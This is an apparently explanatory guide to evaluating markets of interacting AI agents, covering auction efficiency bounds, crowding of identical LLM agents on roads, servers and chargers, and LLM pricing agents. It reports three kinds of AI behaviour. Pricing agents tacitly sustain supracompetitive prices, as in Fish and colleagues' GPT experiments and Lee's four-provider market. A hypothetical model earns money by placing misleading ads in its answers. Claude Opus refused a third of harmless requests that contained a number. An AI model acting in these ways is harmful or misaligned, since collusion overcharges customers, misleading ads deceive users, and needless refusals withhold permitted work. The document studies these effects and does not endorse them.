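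### Learners that have not settled

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only in step 2, where it compares each party's cost with the cost of one fixed alternative. Many learning systems eventually pass that comparison on average without ever reaching an equilibrium. A learner's *regret* is its average cost minus the average cost of the single action that would have worked best in hindsight. If regret shrinks towards zero, the learner's average cost can't stay above the average cost of its part in the best arrangement. Applying step 3 to every round and averaging gives

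average cost ≤ (λC* + R)/(1 − μ),

where R is the total regret that remains. In Pigou's example, if drivers still have an average regret of 1.5 minutes, their average trip takes at most (45 + 1.5)/0.75 = 62 minutes, compared with 60 when regret is zero.

This extension is useful because it covers systems that keep adjusting to one another, but it has conditions. The basic version in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) keeps the players and their values fixed, although a later version in the paper allows values to change at random from round to round. Some learning methods also don't guarantee the vanishing regret that the result requires. For example, fictitious play, in which each player responds to the others' past behaviour, guarantees it only in special cases, such as two-player games where one player has just two strategies, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016).

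### Automated advertising bids

Many advertisers now give software a goal, often a *return-on-spend target*, and let it bid for them. An advertiser with a target of 4 wants at least $4 of sales for every $1 it spends on ads, and its software wins as much sales value as it can within that limit. Saving money doesn't count toward the software's goal, as it would for a bidder seeking profit. If the software wins some ads cheaply, it can overpay for others and still meet the target.

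The usual welfare measure here is *liquid welfare*, the most that advertisers would have been willing and able to pay for the ads they received. If ads bring in $400 of sales for the advertiser with a target of 4, they add $100 to liquid welfare, or $80 if its budget is only $80.

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, credit a 2019 paper by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta with showing that the price of anarchy is at most 2 in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An example from Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World*, comes as close to 2 as one likes. With round numbers, and values scaled so that each advertiser needs at least $1 of value per $1 spent, it looks like this:

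| | Ad slot 1 | Ad slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | $100 | $1 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | $0 | $100 |

Advertiser 1's software multiplies its values by 110 and bids $11,000 for slot 1 and $110 for slot 2. Advertiser 2's software bids its true values. Advertiser 1 wins both slots and pays $0 for the first and $100 for the second, so it gets $101 of value for $100 and meets its target. To win slot 2, advertiser 2 would have to pay $110 for something worth $100 to it, which would break its target. Neither advertiser can improve its result by changing only its own bids. The total value is $101, and the highest possible total is $200, which is 1.98 times as much. This ratio approaches 2 as the $1 value shrinks.

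When advertisers have no budget limits, a short proof shows that the total value is at least half the best possible total. Software with a return-on-spend target gains nothing by bidding below value. So when a slot goes to the wrong advertiser, the advertiser that should have won bid at least its value, and the actual winner paid at least that much. Total payments are therefore at least the value the misallocated slots would have had if correctly allocated. Since no advertiser pays more than the value it receives, the total value is at least that large too. It is also at least the value of the correctly allocated slots. Adding these two bounds shows that twice the actual total is at least the best possible total. Deng and colleagues point out that the argument assumes only that the software meets its targets and doesn't bid below value, not that the bids are in equilibrium.

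The two-slot example also has a good equilibrium, in which advertiser 2 bids $102 for slot 2 and advertiser 1 bids its true values. Each wins the slot it values most, and the total is $200. A platform that could find such equilibria could try to steer its software towards them. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding them is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Even deciding whether a market has an equilibrium with slightly more than half the best possible welfare is hard. Their proof uses specially built markets in which finding a good equilibrium is hard even though finding some equilibrium is easy. Ordinary markets may be easier to steer, but a platform that says its software will find a good equilibrium needs evidence from its own market.

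Changing the auction rules may not improve the guarantee. *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* (Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth, 2022) showed that first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, also have a price of anarchy of exactly 2. Under mild conditions, no auction without randomness does better. A randomised auction lowers the ratio to 1.8 for two bidders, but the advantage disappears as the number of bidders grows.

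Auctions with the same bound can still perform differently, so the bound alone is not enough to compare them. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions*, simulated 100 advertisers competing for a million ad opportunities, and repeated this 100 times with different synthetic data. When bidders could adjust their bids separately for different groups of ads, first-price auctions produced about 6% more welfare than the multi-slot version of the second-price auction, which has the same bound.

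### AI models bidding for prompts

A similar market may develop for AI models' answers. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which models bid to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and receives a reward that depends on the answer's quality. A model's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus the cost of running the model.

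Bidders in a first-price auction bid less than the item is worth to them because they would otherwise make no profit. Suppose one model values a prompt at 10 cents and bids 6, while another values it at 8 cents and bids 7. The second model wins, so the prompt yields 8 cents of value instead of 10.

In general, this kind of auction is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value at equilibrium. This minimum rises to 86.5% if the bidders' values are independent. Trivedi and colleagues showed that close competition also raises it. If the second-best model always values a prompt at α times the average top value or more, the minimum is (1 − 1/e) + α/e, which is about 82% for α = 0.5. A more realistic version of their result allows rivals to fall short on some prompts. If models reach 90% of the average top value at least 90% of the time, the minimum is about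 63% with two such models, 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

They then simulated a market with 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts on mathematics, code, reasoning and general questions. Each model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost proportional to its size. Bidders knew their own value and the type of prompt, but not their rivals' values. The researchers computed a typical equilibrium and an adversarial one, in which bidders chose the bids worst for welfare among those that reduced their own payoff only slightly.

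| Way of assigning prompts | Share of best possible value |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% |
| Best single model for every prompt | 78.1% |
| Best model for each of 20 prompt types | 89.4% |
| Auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% |
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% |

The theoretical minimum for this market was 79.9%, so the actual loss of 0.8% was far below the theoretical maximum of 20.1%. Even on the type of prompt where the auction did worst, it achieved 96.0% at the typical equilibrium and 93.0% at the adversarial one.

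Losses were larger where competition was weak. The adversarial equilibrium lost 5.1% in a group with one strong general model and three weaker ones, compared with 0.8% in a group with two strong general models. The best possible value was almost the same in both groups. An assessor can therefore learn a lot from the usual gap between the best and second-best bidders, which may be easier to measure than the equilibrium.

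The simulated auction probably performs somewhat better than a real one would. The simulation uses the same estimate for the model's belief about its value and for the true value, so no model ever wins a prompt by overrating its own answer. The search that found the adversarial equilibrium may have missed a worse one. Many of the models are small and several generations old, and the gaps between today's models could be wider or narrower.

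### How likely is the worst case?

In the most damaging equilibria, agents tend to do exactly as well by staying put as by switching back to the best arrangement. Suppose three agents share six machines, h1 to h3 and g1 to g3, and a job on a machine takes as many minutes as the number of agents using it. In the best arrangement, agent 1 uses h1 and g1, agent 2 uses h2 and g2, and agent 3 uses h3 and g3, so each needs 2 minutes. Each agent could instead use its two rivals' h machines and the next agent's g machine (agent 1 follows agent 3). If all three do this, every h machine has two users and every g machine has one, so each agent needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. An agent that switched back alone would be the third user of its h machine and the second user of its g machine, so it would still need 5 minutes. Since no agent gains by switching alone, this arrangement is an equilibrium. Its total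 time is 15 minutes, compared with 6 in the best arrangement, and this ratio of 2.5 is the highest possible for this type of problem.

Each agent in this equilibrium would do just as well by switching. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that the same is true of every congestion game that reaches the worst-case ratio, with or without tolls. They conclude that such cases require finely tuned conditions and are unlikely to occur. If the g machines were 1% faster, for example, each agent would need 4.99 minutes in the bad arrangement and 4.98 after switching, so it would move.

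However, if the g machines were 1% slower, switching would take 5.02 minutes and staying 5.01. The bad equilibrium would survive with a ratio of 2.49, so the exact worst case can be rare while cases almost as bad remain possible. Piliouras and colleagues found that common learning methods move away from the worst equilibria in standard examples, and that after a small change like this one, only a negligible share of starting points leads to the bad equilibrium. This is reassuring for systems that start from varied positions and explore, but less so if a vendor ships every system with the same bad default.

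The bound can be tighter when agents would lose by switching away from the current arrangement. Let S be the total extra cost they would face if each switched alone to its part in the best arrangement, as a share of the current total cost. The smoothness algebra then gives a ratio of at most λ/(1 − μ + S). For large parties on linear roads, S = 0.25 lowers the bound from 2.5 to about 1.82. However, calculating S requires knowing the best arrangement, and an assessor who knows that can usually calculate the loss directly.

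### Missing costs and missing people

Like the percentages in the four-firm market, the ratio depends on the zero point, so adding the same unavoidable amount to every outcome changes it. If every driver in Pigou's example must first spend 60 minutes on a shared motorway, the equilibrium trip takes 120 minutes and the best average is 105. The ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.14, although drivers make the same choices and still waste an average of 15 minutes each.

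Formulas fitted to real data can cause a more serious error if they have a negative constant. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that takes 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for each later one, including a reset. The fitted cost for x tasks is 2x − 1, which is positive for one or more tasks but has a negative constant. The bound of 2.5 assumes that constants are not negative, and without that condition the ratio has no upper limit. An evaluator can avoid this error by checking the signs of the fitted coefficients before quoting a textbook bound.

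People outside the welfare measure can lose any amount without changing the ratio. Trivedi and colleagues assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so users' net benefit is always zero. They also leave out side effects, such as a model earning extra by placing an advertisement in its answer. Suppose an honest model's answer is worth 10 cents and a rival's is worth 9, but the rival also earns 2 cents from an advertisement that misleads the user and does 4 cents of harm. The rival can afford to bid up to 11 cents and may well win. If it does, the measured efficiency is 90%, but the full result is 9 + 2 − 4 = 7 cents, or 70% of what the honest model would have provided. Liquid welfare has the same omission because it counts only advertisers. The 2023 simulation by Deng and colleagues partly corrects this by subtracting a cost to users for each ad shown.

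### Systems that never settle

Suppose the travel time on each of two identical roads is 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it. At equilibrium, drivers split evenly and each trip takes 30 minutes. This is also the best arrangement, so the price of anarchy is 1, meaning no loss from separate optimisation. But if every navigation app sends its drivers to whichever road was faster yesterday, they all switch roads together each day and every trip takes 60 minutes, double the optimum.

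Piliouras and colleagues proved that standard learning methods can behave this way in large populations if they react too strongly to recent travel times. When travel time rises with the p-th power of traffic, average travel time can settle at 2ᵖ times the optimum. For p = 4, that is 16 times the optimum, compared with a bound of about 2.15 at equilibrium. Smaller adjustments restore convergence but slow the systems' response to real changes in traffic. Some groups of AI agents likewise get stuck outside any equilibrium.

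The type of learning system can reverse a recommendation. In simulations in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026), second-price auctions earned sellers more than first-price auctions when bidders used contextual bandits, which learn by trial and error which bids work in which circumstances, but the reverse was true when bidders used software that spreads a fixed budget over many auctions. These results concern revenue, not welfare, but they are a good reason to find out which kind of bidding software a market uses before applying a result about equilibria.

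Assessors can use regret as a practical check when logs record the outcomes of options that systems did not take. In the two-road example, a driver who always used the same road would have found it full on half the days and almost empty on the others, for an average trip of about 30 minutes. The apps' drivers spent 60 minutes, so their regret is about 30 minutes, and it is not shrinking. This regret raises the smoothness bound from 40 minutes to (30 + 30)/0.75 = 80 minutes. The bound is still correct but too loose to be useful, so the assessor has to measure the loss directly.

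## Checking for overload when systems share a limited resource

If every navigation app sends its drivers to whichever of two roads was faster yesterday, that road jams while the other stays empty. A price of anarchy of 1 does not rule this out. The same problem can occur wherever systems compete for limited capacity, such as server time, charging points or a hospital's wireless channel. An evaluator has to find out how well the systems spread their demand, how much harm any crowding does and who bears it.

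### Why similar agents crowd together

Suppose 100 agents choose between two equally good depots. If each flips a fair coin, the number at the first depot will usually be between 40 and 60. If they instead all run the same model and read the same status page, they all have the same probability of choosing the first depot. If the page leads the model to pick that depot 95% of the time, about 95 agents will go there, even though none has seen what the others are doing.

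Crowding can also move around. A page might push all the agents towards the first depot today and the second tomorrow, so that both look evenly used over a month. This produces a correlation ρ between the choices of any two agents. If the agents use both options equally often overall, the variance of the daily count is

1 + (N − 1)ρ

times what independent coin flips would give. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, measured a ρ of 0.16 among eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, in a game where the agents on the less crowded side win. Few people would notice so weak a correlation in a single pair of agents, but it multiplies the variance by 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6. With 100 agents and the same correlation, the factor would be 16.8, and the typical deviation from an even split would grow from 5 agents to about 20.

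Testing a single agent can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about a fleet. When Chong and colleagues mixed the model with a smaller, weaker one, a single copy of the stronger model scored 0.11 points a round more than the weaker agents. With six copies among the eleven agents, the stronger model scored 0.33 points a round less than the weaker one. The single copy's small advantage could be due to chance, since each setting was run only one to three times, but the six copies clearly did worse in both of their runs.

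Agents that run on the same model may make the same choice even when they are rewarded for choosing differently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and a group of people to name something, such as a letter or a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from their partner. Two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people, although the models often wrote down the right strategy, which was to pick something obscure. Pairs of different models agreed less often.

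### Separating a steady bias from variation over time

A game with two identical roads shows how to measure the cost. If n of N commuters use a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. With a share p of commuters on the first road, the average trip takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

minutes. That is 60 minutes when the commuters split evenly and 100 when they all use one road.

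Averaging p over many days would be a mistake, because a crowd that changes roads every morning has an average p of one half. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, instead tracked f, the share of commuters who take the road that was less crowded the day before. On any day f equals either p or 1 − p, so it gives the same cost. Averaged over days, this becomes

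mean trip = 60 + 160[(f̄ − ½)² + Var(f)]

where f̄ is the average of f and Var(f) is its variance from day to day. The calculation leaves out days that follow an exact tie, when neither road was less crowded.

If 70% of commuters take yesterday's quieter road every day, the steady bias adds 160 × 0.2² = 6.4 minutes and the variation adds nothing. If the share alternates between 30% and 70%, the average is the ideal 50%, but the variation adds the same 6.4 minutes. The first group needs a different average response, which a reworded message, for example, might produce. Rewording will not help the second group if its members still all react together.

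The formula follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any mixture of people and machines, provided travel time rises linearly with traffic. On roads that jam more abruptly, an evaluator can still calculate the bias and the variance, but they will not add up exactly to the lost time.

### Fifty agents and one added sentence

In the main experiment, 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, played this game for 60 rounds. Each agent saw the rules, its own last five trips and a daily traffic broadcast, and chose a road without communicating with the others. The prompt asked it to consider how other drivers might react. Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts, with ten runs each:

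| Broadcast | Mean trip (min) | Agents changing road each day | Share taking yesterday's quieter road | Lost to steady bias (min) | Lost to variation (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% | 34 | 0.1 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 66% | 69% | 6 | 5 |
| Tip naming the quieter road | 64 | 71% | 54% | 0.4 | 4 |
| Tip plus warning | 95 | 7% | 4% | 34 | 0.2 |

The first two columns of results are medians across runs and the rest are means, so the rows do not add up exactly.

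The one-sentence warning was that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, so the quieter road might become congested. It raised the mean trip from 64 to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents used the same road, avoiding the one that others were expected to switch to. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, for example, each of the 47 spends 95.2 minutes on a trip that any one of them could cut to 26.4 by switching alone. This is far from a Nash equilibrium, yet all ten populations were still stuck in runs extended to 100 rounds.

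With no broadcast, the agents lost just as much time by doing the opposite. After a slow trip, almost all of them switched to the other road, which then became the slow one. The steady-bias column is 34 minutes in both cases, and only f̄ shows whether the agents chased the empty road or avoided it.

Giving the agents evidence that one road was empty helped only a little. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning shortened the mean trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but 87% of choices still went to the slower road. When travel times replaced the warning on day 31, at least 96% of the agents took the empty road that morning and jammed it, and trips averaged 94 to 100 minutes. Trips were much shorter from the next day on and later averaged around 70 minutes, so an evaluator who judged the change after one day would have called it a failure.

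Warning a minority of agents worked better than warning all or none of them. About 70% of agents who saw only travel times took the quieter road, compared with about 4% of warned agents, so warning roughly 30% should bring the average share on that road close to one half. With 12 of 50 agents warned, the mean trip was 63.5 minutes, still longer than the 60.8 minutes expected if each agent chose by an independent coin flip. Mixing the two groups corrected the bias but left much of the variation.

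### Weaker results in other models

The increases were much smaller with two other small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, each run five times per message. The researchers also varied how much GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, and tried a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna.

| Model | Tip (min) | Tip plus warning (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
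| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 |

The small increases for Claude and Gemini are not reassuring, because both populations already crowded badly with the tip alone. Only about a quarter of their choices followed the tip, and the warning cut that to 13%. For Claude, the extra bias added 12.5 minutes, but the agents' steadier responses saved 9.8. Comparing only mean trip times would have missed most of the change in behaviour.

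Reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini less prone to crowding after a warning, but GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting got stuck on one road in all ten runs, whether or not the broadcast included the warning. The result that one sentence causes gridlock therefore holds for one model at one setting. More generally, agents of one kind tend to respond alike, and an evaluator cannot predict the direction or size of their response from another model, or even from the same model with reasoning switched on.

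### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people, in twelve groups of 20, and paid them a bonus for short trips. The six groups that saw travel times averaged 62.0 minutes per trip, and the six that saw the tip plus warning averaged 61.8. Both are about what a group of that size would average if its members chose by coin flip. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip plus warning.

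People also reacted to the broadcasts, but in different ways. Some nearly always took the quieter road, others nearly always avoided it, and most kept their habits through the session, and the group average stayed at 51%. Of the 100 warned agents examined individually, 98 took the quieter road on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 11 of the 120 warned people. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents were told to anticipate other drivers and the people were not. It also cannot prove that varied habits kept the human groups balanced.

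Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. Each group had 20 seats, and there were eight groups for each mix of people and agents.

| Agents among the 20 | Whole group (min) | People (min) | Agents (min) | People taking the quieter road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |

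With fifteen agents and five people, the group averaged 71 minutes, compared with 96 minutes for an all-agent group, and most of the improvement went to the five people. If all fifteen agents take one road, their trip takes 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes, while five people on the other road need only 40. The group average is then 70, and the people cannot lower it further. They came close to that limit by learning to use the road that the agents left empty. They did so without knowing how many agents they faced. When a quarter of the players were agents, people's average guess was 63%.

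If the time an agent loses falls on the person who delegated the trip, a company that reported only the group average would be hiding delays to its own customers. In the game, the agents were not travelling for anyone, so the experiment shows the unequal split but not who would lose the time in practice.

The organisers filled the groups that needed more people first, and some groups shared recruitment sessions, which weakens the statistical evidence that the number of agents alone caused the differences. The burden with fifteen agents is less doubtful, because it follows from almost all of them taking the same road.

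### Nine jobs and one recovered server

The warning on the roads was a forecast about other drivers, but the same team found with computing jobs that crowding can also follow from correct news about what is available. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to finish before a deadline, using either of two servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. Server B worked throughout.

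The researchers scripted the early rounds so that every test reached the same final decision. Nine jobs remained, A could complete six and B could complete two. If m agents chose A and b chose B, the number of completed jobs was

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Sending seven of the nine jobs to A and two to B would complete eight. When the agents saw a record showing that a request had just succeeded at A, four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all nine jobs there. When all nine went to A, six were completed and B was unused. An agent that knew the other eight were going to A would have had a 6 in 9 chance of success there, but would have been certain to succeed at B.

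Agents that choose independently with the same probability could not have avoided part of the loss. At best, they choose A about 74% of the time and complete 7.40 jobs on average. Crowding therefore reduced the number of completed jobs by 1.4 compared with that benchmark, and by 2 compared with a perfect assignment. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, instead lost work by sending most jobs to the smaller server, and completed 4.88.

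Withholding the record would not have helped every model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 2.12 jobs without the record and 6.00 with it. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and for GPT-6 Luna, the record made little difference to the total, because many agents already tried A without it. The Haiku agents all still chose A even when told that nine of them were competing.

The most informative test added a random number to each agent's prompt, with no instruction on how to use it. In one version, all nine agents in a group got the same number, and in the other, each got a different one. Across the experiment, both versions used the same set of prompts.

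| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol chose A 74% of the time when the group shared a number and 73% of the time when the numbers differed. Both averages are very close to the best rate for independent agents, so the steady bias was practically zero. The whole difference of 2.13 jobs came from correlation between the agents' choices. An evaluator who checked only how often agents chose each server would have rated the two versions equal.

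Different numbers spread the demand only in Sol and Gemini, and they had no effect on Haiku. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number, so a fix that works for one model can cause failures in another.

Crowding also does no harm when there is enough room. If n jobs remain, with h rounds left and capacities a and b per round, sending every job to A wastes

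min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}

completions. With nine jobs and one round this is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with nine jobs and a second round, it is zero. Haiku's results matched the formula in every case, which means that unanimous choices alone are not evidence of a problem.

### Is there a critical ratio of capacity to agents?

The number of places per agent clearly matters, but Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, goes further, claiming that more sophisticated agents cause more overload when the ratio of capacity to agents (C/N) is below about 0.5 and less when it is above. Operators know this ratio in advance, so the rule would be very convenient. In Johnson's example, seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five chargers should run diverse models that learn.

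The main experiment used seven agents built on six language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. In each round a model read the recent numbers of requests and predicted the next one. The simulation's code added up the probabilities of all predictions that fell within capacity, to get q, and the agent then requested access with probability

dq + (1 − d)(1 − q).

An agent's disposition d is 1 if it follows its model's forecast and 0 if it does the opposite. In the more sophisticated populations, d changed with experience, and the most sophisticated one also sorted agents into groups with similar dispositions. When the resource could serve only one agent at a time, that population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, while the agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time.

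These models have between 124 and 410 million parameters and are several years old. Johnson replies that small devices without a reliable connection will run small models in small groups. That is a fair defence for that use, but it gives no reason to extend the rule to today's large models. The grouping mechanism was also built into the code, so the study does not show that agents would form factions by themselves.

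A bigger problem is the simple population that does best under scarcity. Its agents flip independent coins that request access with probability C/N. Whoever sets that rate must know the true capacity and the number of agents, and the other populations' agents know neither. Seven coins are enough to show how much this matters. The table compares coins set to C/N with plain fair coins:

| Capacity for seven agents | C/N | Overload, coins set to C/N | Overload, fair coins |
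|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |

The fair coins do worse below a ratio of 0.5 and better above it, although neither set has any intelligence. The fair coins produce an average of 3.5 requests whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that demand in the most elaborate population also stayed around three or four, even when more places were free. Much of the crossover could therefore come from how the benchmark sets its rate. This would not explain the differences among the sophisticated populations, such as why grouping reduces overload when places are scarce and slightly increases it when they are plentiful.

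Overload is also only half of the problem; the other half is unused capacity. At a capacity of five, agents that flip fair coins rarely cause overload because they leave places unused, and agents that never requested anything would score perfectly on overload. The advice to run identical cheap software follows only if that software includes a real random draw at the correct rate. Identical cars that read the same display and apply the same fixed rule would all arrive at the charger together.

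For larger models, Johnson relies on *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), in which groups of three or four agents shared one or two places. Larger models overloaded the places in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 26% to 31% for coins set to C/N in two of the set-ups. But Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other settings, so model size may not be the cause. On the two roads, more reasoning helped one model and hurt another. An evaluator should treat C/N as a reason to test a particular population, not as a way to predict the result.

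### A checklist for shared resources

- *Capacity per agent.* Count how many agents may want the resource at once and how much it can serve before their deadlines. Then calculate what would happen if they all chose the same option. If everyone would still be served in time, crowding is harmless for now, and the evaluator can work out how many more agents would change that.

- *Shared inputs.* List every forecast, status page and instruction that many agents read, and run the population with each one present, absent and sent to only some agents. Use the exact format planned for deployment. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, populations of GPT agents fell into step when they read numerical summaries of the others' positions and did not when they read histograms. Claude agents did the reverse when the influence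 between agents was strong.

- *Similarity of models.* Find out what share of the agents run the same model, and test groups with that share and, if possible, the real number of agents. Estimate the bias and the variance separately from the logs. If the agents move together, try giving them different inputs, and check that each model actually responds to the difference.

- *Distribution of the burden.* Report average results separately for people, for the customers of each system and for anyone affected who uses none of them. Repeat the measurement after people have had time to adapt, because on the roads the gap between people and agents widened as people learned which road the agents avoided.

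## Checking whether pricing systems raise prices together

When pricing systems settle on the same high price, their owners gain and customers pay more, whereas agents that crowd onto one road waste their own owners' time. A *supracompetitive price* is one above the Nash equilibrium price of the one-round pricing game. Sellers' pricing programs can reach such prices without exchanging messages. An evaluator has to find out whether prices are too high, what keeps them there, and which features of the systems would bring them down.

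### How prices stay high without an agreement

In the four-firm market used earlier, each firm earns 0.201 a round at the joint-monopoly price of 2.054 and 0.081 at the Nash price of 1.331. If one firm cuts its price to 1.60 while the others stay at 2.054, it earns 0.355 in that round, and each rival's profit falls to about 0.10. If the firms competed only once, each would want to undercut the others, and the high price would not last.

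Repetition changes this if the firms can see and remember each other's prices. Suppose each firm charges 2.054 as long as everyone did so in the last round, and otherwise charges 1.331 forever. Economists call this rule a *grim trigger*. Undercutting now gains 0.154 once and costs 0.120 in every later round. If a dollar of profit in the next round is worth δ dollars today, keeping the high price pays when

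0.201/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.355 + 0.081δ/(1 − δ),

which holds for any δ of at least 0.56. A firm that reprices every day has a δ very close to 1.

The punishment can also be short. One round at the Nash price costs the undercutter less than it gained, but two rounds cost it 0.239, which is more than it gained. A two-round price war followed by a return to 2.054 therefore deters any firm with a δ above about 0.74. The firms need no contact, because each can see from the posted prices when to punish and when to stop.

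This shows that high prices can last, but not that they will arise. The same firms could charge 1.331 forever, and that would be an equilibrium too. Only experiments can show which outcome a particular pricing system reaches.

### The collusion index

Researchers usually summarise such experiments with the *collusion index*:

Δ = (observed profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

It is 0 when firms earn the Nash profit and 1 when they earn the joint-monopoly profit. A *price index* does the same with prices. In the four-firm market, the two indices come out as follows when all firms charge the same price:

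| Common price | Profit per firm | Collusion index | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 0.035 | −0.39 | −0.26 |
| 1.331 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0.180 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 2.054 | 0.201 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | −0.40 | 2.31 |

The collusion index is based on profit alone, so it is almost the same in the top row, a price war, as in the bottom row, where most customers have left. The price index separates the two cases. The collusion index is also a poor guide to prices near the monopoly level, where profit barely changes with price. At a price of 1.80, firms make 82% of the possible profit gain with only 65% of the price increase.

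### From Q-learning to language models

The modern experiments began with Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), who put two Q-learning programs in a two-firm version of this market. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given recent prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. As Lee recounts, the programs reached prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. However, they needed a long and costly training period and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was doubtful that real shops would use them.

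Language models can set prices without long training on the task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or say that its rival was software.

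The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a hint that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but profits were close to the monopoly level with the first and lower with the second. Agents without the hint still answered correctly every time they were asked whether lower prices sell more, so they did not need it.

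To find out why prices stayed up, Fish and colleagues reset the markets to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price rose by an average of 0.039, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both tests erased the agent's other notes, but the prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered.

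The evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its rival had cut in the previous round, and part of each change carried over to later rounds. If that average response held for every cut, a firm that permanently lowered its price from the monopoly level of 1.92 to 1.82 would earn about 10% more, because its rival would lower its own price by only 0.02. Agents may respond more strongly to large cuts, which this regression did not measure separately. But the agents' concern about price wars seems to have done more to keep prices up than any punishment they carried out.

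Fish and colleagues repeated the first-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Prices averaged 1.79, between the two-firm Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The profits they report give a collusion index of 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every run, the index would have been 0.89, so prices must have differed widely between runs or between the two firms. The result confirms that newer models can overprice, but the average price does not describe a typical market.

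### Four providers' models in one market

Competing shops may well buy software built on different models. Lee tested this by filling the four-firm market with models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. There were eleven compositions: four with a single model, six with two firms on each of two models, and one with all four. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the agents could not communicate. The table covers the last 50 rounds of eight compositions:

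| Market | Collusion index | Mean price | Runs far above the monopoly price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 4 | 19 |
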